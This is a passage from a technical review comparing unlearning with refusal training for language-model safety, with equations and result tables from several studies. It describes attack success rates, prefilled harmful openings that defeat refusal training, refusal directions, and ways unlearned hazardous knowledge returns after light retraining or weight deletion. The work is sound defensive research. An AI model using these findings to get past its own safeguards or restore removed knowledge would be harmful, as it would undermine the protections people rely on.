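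$$L_{\text{old}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_\phi + \Delta}\big), \qquad L_{\text{match}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0 + \Delta} \,\|\, p_{\theta_\phi + \Delta}\big)$$

The first compares the updated model with one that never received the update. The second gives both models the same update, so they differ only in the defence.

Suppose the unlearned model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and later training correctly moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. If the defended model learns the same thing, $L_{\text{match}}$ is zero. $L_{\text{old}}$ is about 0.22, and training to reduce it would push the model back toward 0.5, undoing what it had learned. In general, with $q_0$ and $q_\Delta$ as the reference's predictions before and after the update and $p_\phi$ as those of the defended model, the gradients differ by

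$$\nabla L_{\text{old}} - \nabla L_{\text{match}} = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \big(q_\Delta(i) - q_0(i)\big) \log p_\phi(i)\right]$$

The difference vanishes only if the update has no effect on the retain set's predictions.

Li and colleagues tested both references on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it had unlearned facts about invented authors from TOFU. The base method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The recovery column shows how much the model's answers overlap with the forgotten answers after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. The last column shows the model's accuracy at classifying news articles after it was trained on that task.

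| Model | Retained facts | Recovery of forgotten facts | News classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no defence | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Defence, reference without the update | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Defence, reference with the update | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two defences perform almost identically on retained facts and on recovery, and the first would, if anything, score slightly higher on a standard retention test. Yet the model with the first defence learned the new task worse than an undefended model, while the model with the second learned it better. Giving the retention loss more weight widened the gap. With three times the weight, accuracy was 74.4 per cent for the first defence and 84.6 per cent for the second.

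These experiments concerned facts about authors and, on a second benchmark, real people, so they don't establish how the defence would work for harmful responses. But a matched baseline can be used more widely. Here it would be a copy of each original model trained further on ordinary text, the same control needed for WPN's harmless rate. If the GPT-Neo copies' LAMBADA scores also rose by several points, the rise would be an effect of further training, and the unlearned models should have to match the higher scores.

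## How unlearning differs from refusal training

Refusal training can also reduce harmful replies. It needs no harmful answers as training data, and it gives the user a readable reply. Either method can bring the rate of harmful replies to undisguised harmful questions close to zero, so a test with such questions often can't distinguish them. Their losses change different probabilities, which matters most when someone disguises a request.

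### What each loss changes

Take a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$. In their simplest forms, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{forget}} = \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)$$

Lowering the first makes the refusal more probable. Lowering the second, which is gradient ascent, makes the harmful answer less probable.

Refusal training also lowers the probability of a harmful opening, because probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, the harmful token had probability 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the token at 0.1 begins a refusal. One step of refusal training with a step size of 1 raises its probability to 0.32 and lowers the harmful token's to 0.46, whereas a step of gradient ascent lowered the harmful token's only to 0.59. If the refusal token instead starts at 0.001 and the remaining token at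 0.299, ascent lowers the harmful token's probability more, to 0.56 compared with 0.61 for refusal training. For the first token, ascent therefore has the advantage only if refusals are rare to begin with, which limits Yao and colleagues' argument that ascent is efficient because it lowers the probability of harmful tokens directly, while RLHF has to do so indirectly.

The bigger difference is in the rest of the answer. The probability of a harmful answer with $T$ tokens is

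$$\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_{h,t} \mid x, y_{h,<t})$$

Refusal training uses only refusals, so its loss has no term for the tokens that follow a harmful opening. It can make the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely and leave the probabilities of the later tokens almost unchanged. Suppose a harmful answer of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 1.71, and refusal training cuts only the probability of its first token, from 0.7 to 0.001. The average loss rises by $\log(700)/100 \approx 0.066$, and the perplexity rises only to about 1.83. The model will rarely begin this answer, but if it does, it will probably finish it. The forget loss used in unlearning includes every token of the answer, so it lowers the later probabilities too.

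### Direct preference optimization

DPO's loss contains both responses. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

The gradient is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)\big]$$

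$\beta$ controls how wide the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer becomes before the push fades. It doesn't directly divide the effort between them, because they have equal weight in the brackets. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when $\beta m$ reaches about 4.6. With $\beta = 1$, this happens once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown by a factor of about 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

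$\beta$ still indirectly affects how much DPO unlearns, because a refusal's probability can't exceed 1. If the refusal's log-probability starts at −20, it can rise by at most 20. A gap of 4.6 could come entirely from that rise, but a gap of 46 requires the harmful answer's log-probability to fall by at least 26. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Safe Unlearning, therefore count DPO with a small $\beta$ as an unlearning method.

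DPO doesn't guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful response, which also widens if both fall and the harmful one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They observed it even when training on one prompt with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

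Training a model to prefer one refusal to another can make it more likely to answer "Yes", as a small example shows. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final representation and a vector for that token. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (1, 0). A step of length 1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap widens as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

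Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The effect was strongest for pairs of responses with similar representations. Removing those pairs from the training data prevented the drop and worked better than adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred responses. A detailed harmful answer and a refusal are usually quite different, so the risk of such a drop should be smaller when every pair contrasts the two.

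DPO's results also vary between models. In the medical experiments of Sasaki and colleagues, attack success rates ranged from 3.5 to 28.6 per cent after DPO but stayed below 1 per cent after Exclusive Unlearning.

### A comparison on 100 harmful questions

In a 2024 study, revised in 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared refusal training with several unlearning methods by applying them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with the same harmful questions. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, trained on 100 and tested on the other 100. None of the training questions was disguised.

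Safe Unlearning uses the refusal training loss, including its term for ordinary conversations, and adds a term that lowers the probability of the harmful answers. Comparing the two methods therefore shows fairly directly what the added term contributes. The undefended models were also trained on the ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues note that this may have weakened the models' original refusals, so they may be less safe than the released versions.

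The table gives results on unseen questions. The hand-written attacks are ten prompts that disguise or reframe a question, and PAIR is an automated attack. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refused. Perplexity is measured on harmful answers written by another model.

| Model and training | Hand-written attacks | PAIR | Perplexity of harmful answers | Over-refusal |
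|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, undefended | 67.8% | 80% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1, refusal training | 54.3% | 69% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1, DPO with large β | 24.1% | 48% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1, DPO with small β | 0.2% | 14% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1, RMU | 0.5% | 9% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1, Circuit Breakers | 3.9% | 7% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 15% | 589,000 | 29.6% |
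| Mistral, undefended | 74.2% | 73% | 1.84 | 2.8% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 27.3% | 65% | 1.96 | 5.6% |
| Mistral, DPO with large β | 7.7% | 41% | 39.9 | 17.6% |
| Mistral, DPO with small β | 0.4% | 25% | 16,700,000 | 24.4% |
| Mistral, RMU | 14.6% | 52% | 4,580 | 2.0% |
| Mistral, Circuit Breakers | 7.4% | 19% | 21,500 | 10.0% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 26% | 763,000 | 7.2% |

On Llama-3.1, the hand-written attacks succeeded 67.8 per cent of the time without a defence, 54.3 per cent after refusal training and 0.8 per cent after Safe Unlearning. On the questions used in training, the figures were 65.4, 56.0 and 0.1 per cent. It therefore made little difference whether the model had trained on a question. Refusal training helped much more on Mistral, but Safe Unlearning still worked clearly better.

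Refusal training raised the perplexity of harmful answers on Llama-3.1 only from 1.71 to 1.74, which fits the earlier calculation. The text after the opening must therefore have stayed about as probable as before. When an attack supplied a harmful opening for the reply, it succeeded on 88 per cent of unseen questions after refusal training and on none after Safe Unlearning. DPO's results depended on $\beta$, as one would expect from its gradient. When $\beta$ was large, the harmful answers on Llama-3.1 remained probable and many attacks worked, whereas a small $\beta$ gave results similar to those of Safe Unlearning.

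Beyond a certain point, higher perplexity on harmful answers didn't mean fewer successful attacks. On Llama-3.1, the perplexity of harmful answers was about 50 times as high under Circuit Breakers as under RMU, yet the hand-written attacks succeeded more often against Circuit Breakers.

Safe Unlearning also outperformed refusal training on one smaller model and two larger ones. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, hand-written attacks succeeded between 22.7 and 40.1 per cent of the time after refusal training, and at most 0.6 per cent of the time after Safe Unlearning.

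The main drawback of Safe Unlearning was over-refusal. Llama-3.1 refused 29.6 per cent of the 250 safe prompts after Safe Unlearning, compared with 4.4 per cent after refusal training. The difference was much smaller for Mistral, which refused 7.2 per cent after Safe Unlearning and 5.6 per cent after refusal training. General ability hardly changed. Llama-3.1 scored 6.78 on MT-Bench after Safe Unlearning and 6.74 without a defence.

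Circuit Breakers largely avoided over-refusal on Llama-3.1, with an over-refusal rate of 5.2 per cent and an attack success rate of 3.9 per cent. A model can therefore resist attacks strongly without refusing many harmless requests. On Mistral, however, Circuit Breakers had a higher over-refusal rate than Safe Unlearning. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with Circuit Breakers gave nonsensical replies to harmful questions more often than those with Safe Unlearning. If they also replied this way to harmless questions, the over-refusal rate might not include those replies.

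### Why forgetting spreads to unseen harms

When a model unlearns harmful answers about theft, it also stops giving harmful answers about bomb-making. Zhang and colleagues call this spread to new subjects a ripple effect, and attribute it to the similarity between harmful answers on different subjects.

Two-dimensional maps of the representations in Llama-3.1's last layer show plain harmful questions in one cluster and the same questions inside attack prompts in separate clusters. Refusal training on plain questions should therefore carry over to other plain questions but much less to disguised ones. The harmful answers stay similar however the request is phrased, so unlearning, which makes those answers less probable, should work against many disguises at once.

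Harmful answers on different subjects also cluster together on these maps, away from answers to harmless requests. They share practical steps, such as using a false identity, and phrases that introduce a list of instructions. Training against a few of these answers would then lower the probability of others nearby.

The effect of Safe Unlearning on such phrases depends on the prompt. In one harmful answer, the probability of the opening "Here" fell from 0.354 to about 2 in 100 billion. In the answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan, it fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. Since "Here" contains no dangerous knowledge, the model has learned not to begin a helpful answer to a harmful question, which is close to what refusal training teaches.

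The very high perplexities also suggest that training directly lowered the probability of harmful answers, rather than just removing knowledge. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that considered every token equally likely would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The unlearned model's perplexity on harmful answers is 589,000, which means it gives them less probability than it would by picking tokens at random. A model that had never read about a crime would still give a grammatical English description of it a far higher probability.

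Some of the ripple effect on perplexity may come from writing style, because the same open model wrote the harmful answers for both training and testing. Shared style can't explain the low attack success rates, because each tested model wrote its own replies, so those rates are the better evidence that the effect spreads. But they measure only whether the model gives harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't use a test such as WMDP to check whether it had lost the underlying facts.

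The effect was weaker for requests that people can fulfil in many different ways. Many of the successful PAIR attacks were requests for persuasive articles, such as one claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. Two such articles may share few arguments, whereas two sets of bomb-making instructions overlap a great deal. In a further test on 240 questions from 16 risk categories, Safe Unlearning also had trouble with subtle harms, such as biased judgements about people, and with requests whose harm depends on context or policy.

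Closely related harmless knowledge mostly survived unlearning. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge in the harmful answers, such as how a city's water supply works. Llama-3.1 gave detailed and useful answers to 97 per cent of them and Mistral to 99 per cent. Ko and colleagues found far more damage in a similar test of other methods, but they used only TruthfulQA as the retain set, while Safe Unlearning used 1,000 varied conversations. Llama-3.1's over-refusal rate on XSTest was 29.6 per cent, but XSTest's prompts are designed to sound harmful, and GPT-4o's questions mostly don't.

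### Whether 100 refusals are a fair baseline

Using the same questions for both treatments makes it easier to see what the extra loss term does, but it doesn't show how well refusal training can work. After refusal training, Llama-3.1 still gave harmful answers to 16 per cent of the plain questions it had trained on, compared with 20 per cent without a defence. A model that still fails on its own training questions has probably had too little training. More passes over the data or more weight on the refusals might have helped. Developers also usually have many more than 100 examples and can include disguised questions.

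*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the last point by comparing Safe Unlearning with RSFT, a form of refusal training that simulates an attacker and repeatedly trains the model on the prompts that expose its weaknesses. Across 16 comparisons on two models, RSFT had the lower attack success rate in ten, Safe Unlearning in five, and they tied in one. The table gives results on a large mixed set of attack prompts and over-refusal on XSTest. JPU is Wang and colleagues' own method.

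| Training | Attack success, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Over-refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Over-refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| RSFT | 15.2% | 36.4% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 27.8% | 15.7% | 5.4% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

Refusal training can thus do about as well as Safe Unlearning when its prompts include attacks, though RSFT reduced general ability more. RSFT lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.51, while Safe Unlearning lowered it to 7.82.

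This comparison has its own problems. RSFT trained on attack prompts, which Safe Unlearning in its original form doesn't use. The original models already resisted most of the attacks, which left less room for either method to improve them. Safe Unlearning also had surprisingly little effect. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered attack success on the mixed set by less than one percentage point, far less than Zhang and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the attacks, the models or the way Wang and colleagues ran Safe Unlearning, a rival to their own method.

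The two studies together support the claim that, with 100 undisguised questions, training against the harmful answers protects a model far better than training on refusals alone. Neither study establishes that unlearning would keep this advantage over refusal training with plenty of varied data.

### The comparison with RLHF

In 2023, Yao and colleagues claimed that unlearning could outperform RLHF with 2 per cent of its computing time. They tested this on OPT-1.3B with data from PKU-SafeRLHF. In their comparison, full RLHF includes a first stage of supervised fine-tuning.

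The table includes a reward score from a separate model that rates the quality of replies to normal prompts. Scores closer to zero are better here. Each harmful rate comes from 200 prompts.

| Training | Harmful rate, trained prompts | Harmful rate, new prompts | Diversity, new prompts | Reward, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.804 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.807 | −2.92 |
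| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.876 | −3.21 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.101 | −3.84 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.818 | −2.98 |
| Ascent and fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.816 | −3.26 |

Models trained with gradient ascent alone gave harmful replies less often than those trained with RLHF, but their replies to harmful prompts were mostly whitespace or nonsense. Ascent with mismatched answers did slightly worse than RLHF on the trained prompts. On new prompts, the harmful reply rates for these two methods were 7 and 7.5 per cent, or 14 and 15 replies, and a difference of one reply doesn't show that either method is better.

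The version that trains on a fixed refusal instead of mismatched answers best supports the claim. Its diversity was close to RLHF's, and 8 of its 400 replies to harmful prompts were harmful, against 23 of 400 for RLHF. If the prompts are independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But this version includes refusal training, and the result comes from a single run on a small model from 2022.

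Yao and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair to unlearning, because RLHF also had good answers to learn from. But it was also unfair to RLHF, which they ran with mostly default settings while tuning the loss weights for the fixed-refusal version. Part of RLHF's computing time also went toward improving replies in general, which the harmful rate doesn't measure.

The 2 per cent figure is plausible for that procedure, which Yao and colleagues timed on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train language models. It doesn't apply to refusal training in general. Yao and colleagues say unlearning takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report that each defence they tested took about two hours on three GPUs. A developer choosing between DPO and unlearning would have little reason to expect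 unlearning to be fifty times faster.

### How refusal works inside a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which helps to explain why harmful answers stay so probable after refusal training. When tested on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B's chat version began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

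Starting responses with a refusal opening reduced harmful output even from the pre-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. Depending on the opening, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent for Gemma-7B. Pre-training had already taught both models how a text continues after someone declines, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal opening likely.

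Qi and colleagues tested whether refusal training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's response. They measured the KL divergence between the chat and pre-trained models at each token of a harmful answer, and found that it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. As a result, the chat models often continued a harmful answer once it had begun, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent when enough harmful tokens were already in place.

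Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data and the reward. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't normally include replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores replies written by the language model. Once nearly all of those replies begin with a refusal, training rarely includes text that follows a harmful opening.

Refusal training can have a deeper effect if the training examples change. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more resistant to several common attacks. They tested models that are now old, but the problem seems to persist, as *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the conversation and make an explicit decision before it answers, so the training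 mostly affects the assessment.

A model may continue a harmful answer even though its representations contain the information needed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through replies, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's representation of it. As replies grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart from this representation, while the replies' ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

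*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended on a single direction in the models' internal representations. This suggests that refusal training adds a fairly simple control on whether the model answers and leaves its ability to answer largely intact.

Later studies complicate this picture. *Minionese* (2026) describes two from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and for lack of ability. Each had its own direction,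 but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

Unlearning may sometimes act through this control rather than remove the answers behind it. Ronchetti's gradient ascent on technical text, for example, seems to have worked mainly by making existing refusals more likely. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine whether Safe Unlearning relies on the same directions as refusal training.

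The effect of unlearning can also depend on the form of the prompt. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had been trained with Eraser, an unlearning method. They compared the parameters that mattered most for plain harmful questions with those that mattered for successful attacks. The two sets overlapped very little in the middle layers, but the overlap grew in later layers. This suggests that Eraser changed how the model processed plain questions but left other ways to reach a harmful answer. Such measures of importance are approximate, and the result may not hold for other unlearning methods.

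### Methods that combine the two

Many methods described as unlearning also teach or preserve refusals. The table sorts them by what their losses do.

| Method | Effect on refusals | Effect on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Raises their probability | Lowers it indirectly, mainly at the opening |
| Gradient ascent | None directly | Lowers their probability |
| Ascent and fixed refusal | Raises the probability of one sentence | Lowers their probability |
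| DPO | Usually raises their probability | Lowers their probability, more so with a small β |
| Safe Unlearning | Raises their probability | Lowers their probability |
| Circuit Breakers | Preserves existing refusals, if the developer adds them to the retain set | Disrupts their representations |
| JPU | Raises the probability of a standard refusal | No separate term |

The simplest combination is gradient ascent with training on a fixed refusal. Yao and colleagues didn't train a model on the refusal alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each part contributed to the fall to 1 per cent. They also suggest leaving the training unchanged and using software to replace any nonsensical reply with a set sentence. The user would see the same refusal, but the model would not have learned to give it.

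Wang and colleagues define unlearning broadly enough to include training a model to give a fixed refusal. Their method, JPU, finds attack prompts that the current model doesn't refuse and identifies the small share of connections that contribute most to a harmful reply. It then trains those connections to produce a standard refusal and to move the model's representations toward those of safe replies. Another term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities. JPU is closer to refusal training by the distinction used here, because its loss doesn't directly lower the probability of a harmful answer.

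JPU nevertheless had the lowest attack success rate on the mixed set for both models, and refused fewer safe prompts than the originals did. The result probably overstates JPU's performance somewhat, because its training prompts and the mixed test set drew on the same collection of 50 harmful questions and several of the same kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues didn't report the perplexity of harmful answers, so it isn't clear whether JPU also made those answers less probable once a reply had begun.

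## Whether the harmful behaviour is removed or only suppressed

A model can stop giving harmful answers while most of what produced them stays in its weights. Unlearning has then only suppressed the behaviour, and a small change to the model may bring it back. The behaviour counts as removed only if it stays absent after changes that shouldn't teach it again. Researchers test this by training the model a little further, storing its weights less precisely, or looking for the missing answers in its representations. Most of the evidence is about hazardous knowledge, measured with WMDP questions, and much less is about harmful replies.

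### A definition and a test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through the information left in the weights. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the training data had reflected this. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the trained weights and $U$ as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

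$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the weights reduce uncertainty about the answer. A choice between two equally likely years contains one bit. If someone could work out the right year from the weights 90 per cent of the time, the weights would hold at least 0.53 bits about it. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

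Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use a test. They collect facts that are independent of one another, split them into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and make the model unlearn both. They then retrain the model on $T$ and ask it about $V$. Since the facts in $T$ don't help the model work out those in $V$, correct answers about $V$ must come from information still in the weights. The retraining undoes whatever was hiding $T$, and because the same procedure hid $V$, those facts tend to return too.

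This test is hard to apply to harmful behaviour. Harmful answers about theft and bomb-making have a lot in common, as Zhang and colleagues found with Safe Unlearning, whereas two people's birthdays are independent. Retraining on some harmful answers would therefore teach almost any model to give others, whether or not it had given them before. A test for behaviour needs to train the model further on harmless text instead, like the ordinary instructions that partly reversed Exclusive Unlearning.

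### The 2024 results

Deeb and Roger applied their test to Llama 3 8B, using the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent. They then retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others.

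They measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. The original model received the same retraining, so practice with the question format can't explain the result. However, the rate counts lucky guesses. If, after retraining, the original model scored 65 per cent on four-option questions and the unlearned one scored 57.2 per cent, the recovery rate would be 88 per cent, but only about 80 per cent of the accuracy above guessing would have returned.

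Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before having it unlearn them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts learned this way than on facts from pre-training. Benchmarks such as TOFU also use fine-tuned facts, so they may make unlearning look more permanent than it is in practice.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training by DPO. The table shows the accuracy of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

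| Change to the trained model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Training on five examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from the representations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Training on ten harmless examples restored almost all of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Less accuracy returned with NPO, but NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. Both unlearning methods were about as easy to reverse as DPO. Łucki and colleagues accept that any model can relearn a subject with enough training, but here the knowledge returned far too quickly to be explained by relearning.

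The results from deleting weights are even harder to explain as new learning, because deletion gives the model no text to learn from. When Łucki and colleagues deleted only 0.9 per cent of the weights of the RMU model, its accuracy on biology questions rose from 29.9 to 54.0 per cent. The biology knowledge must already have been in the remaining weights, and the deleted ones had been interfering with it.

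The size of the recovery depends partly on how well the tester retrains the model. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou trained an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the forget set, and its accuracy reached only 48.4 per cent. Łucki and colleagues had reached 62.4 per cent with five examples. A developer who tests with poorly chosen training settings could easily conclude that a fragile method is robust.

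### Newly recruited suppressors

In 2026, Li and colleagues offered an explanation for this fragility in their paper on dual-constrained erasure. They argue that gradient ascent often leaves the parameters that promote a harmful answer as they are and recruits others to work against them. To see which parameters do what, they compute an attribution score for each parameter $\theta_i$:

$$A_i = \theta_i \,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

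The score is roughly how much the log-probability of the answer $y$ would fall if the parameter were set to zero. It is positive if the parameter promotes the answer and negative if the parameter suppresses it.

Suppose one group of parameters adds 5 to the logit of a harmful answer. Training could eliminate this effect by shrinking the group's contribution to zero or by making another group contribute −5. The model's output is the same either way. But if later training halves the −5, 2.5 of the original 5 returns, whereas shrinking the first group's contribution to zero leaves no hidden contribution to restore.

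Their remedy, FDCU, scales down some of the changes that unlearning would make. Let $f_i$ measure how important parameter $i$ is for ordinary text, and let $h_i$ be 1 if its attribution score for the harmful answer is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. The update becomes

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \frac{1}{1+\alpha f_i} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\beta h_i} \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

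The first factor protects general ability and the second discourages new suppressors. Li and colleagues describe the second factor as a strict prohibition, but their setting of $\beta = 20$ only reduces the change to 1/21 of its normal size.

The table compares FDCU with four other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It shows accuracy on WMDP before and after retraining on a fifth of the forget set. ELM trains the model toward its own predictions after shifting them away from the hazardous subject. SSIUU penalises the growth of suppressors. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) removes the components of each update that hazardous text shares with most other text.

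| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Computer security, before | Computer security, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 41.2% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

Retraining raised accuracy by 14.8 points on biology and 24.2 points on computer security after gradient ascent, but made almost no difference after FDCU. CIR, a 2025 method whose loss function FDCU uses for this task, did practically as well. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so the 0.9-point gap between FDCU and CIR is well within sampling error.

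Li and colleagues also tested harmful replies, which is closer to the aim of removing the harmful correspondence. The table shows what share of replies to disguised harmful requests contained refusal words, before and after further training.

| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | FDCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6%, then 70.7% | 86.9%, then 78.6% | 93.9%, then 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9%, then 54.8% | 79.6%, then 57.7% | 91.0%, then 88.6% |
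| Qwen-3-8B | 67.4%, then 56.9% | 84.3%, then 62.8% | 89.1%, then 87.9% |

Further training made even the original models, which had unlearned nothing, refuse less often, so they serve as a baseline. It lowered Llama's refusal rate by 8.3 points in the model unlearned with gradient ascent and by 8.9 points in the original, so the first drop is no evidence that the unlearning was shallow. For the two Qwen models, the unlearned versions' drop was more than twice as large as the originals', which is much better evidence of suppression.

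Li and colleagues don't make entirely clear what the further training consisted of. They call it benign in one place and a subset of the forget set in another. Both descriptions could be true, because the forget set in this experiment contains descriptive statements about things named in harmful requests.

The idea that suppressors make unlearning fragile was checked by repeating the test on Qwen2.5-3B without the constraint on suppressors. The refusal rate after unlearning hardly changed, at 90.5 per cent, but it fell to 81.2 per cent after further training, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full method. This result fits the idea. However, a version that restricted randomly chosen parameters lost only 2.5 points, from 82.1 to 79.6 per cent, so limiting the changes may help in itself, whichever parameters are restricted.

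### Large and small components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the model's representations to find out why unlearning is fragile. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in the representations of hazardous text. Unlearning mainly changed the representations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes along the many minor directions were harder to reverse.

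A simplified mathematical model of training gives the reason. If the representations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, then after $t$ steps of retraining the share of the change that has been undone is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has undone only about 4.5 per cent along the second. The formula also implies that minor directions would eventually recover, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the gradients along them tend to cancel out.

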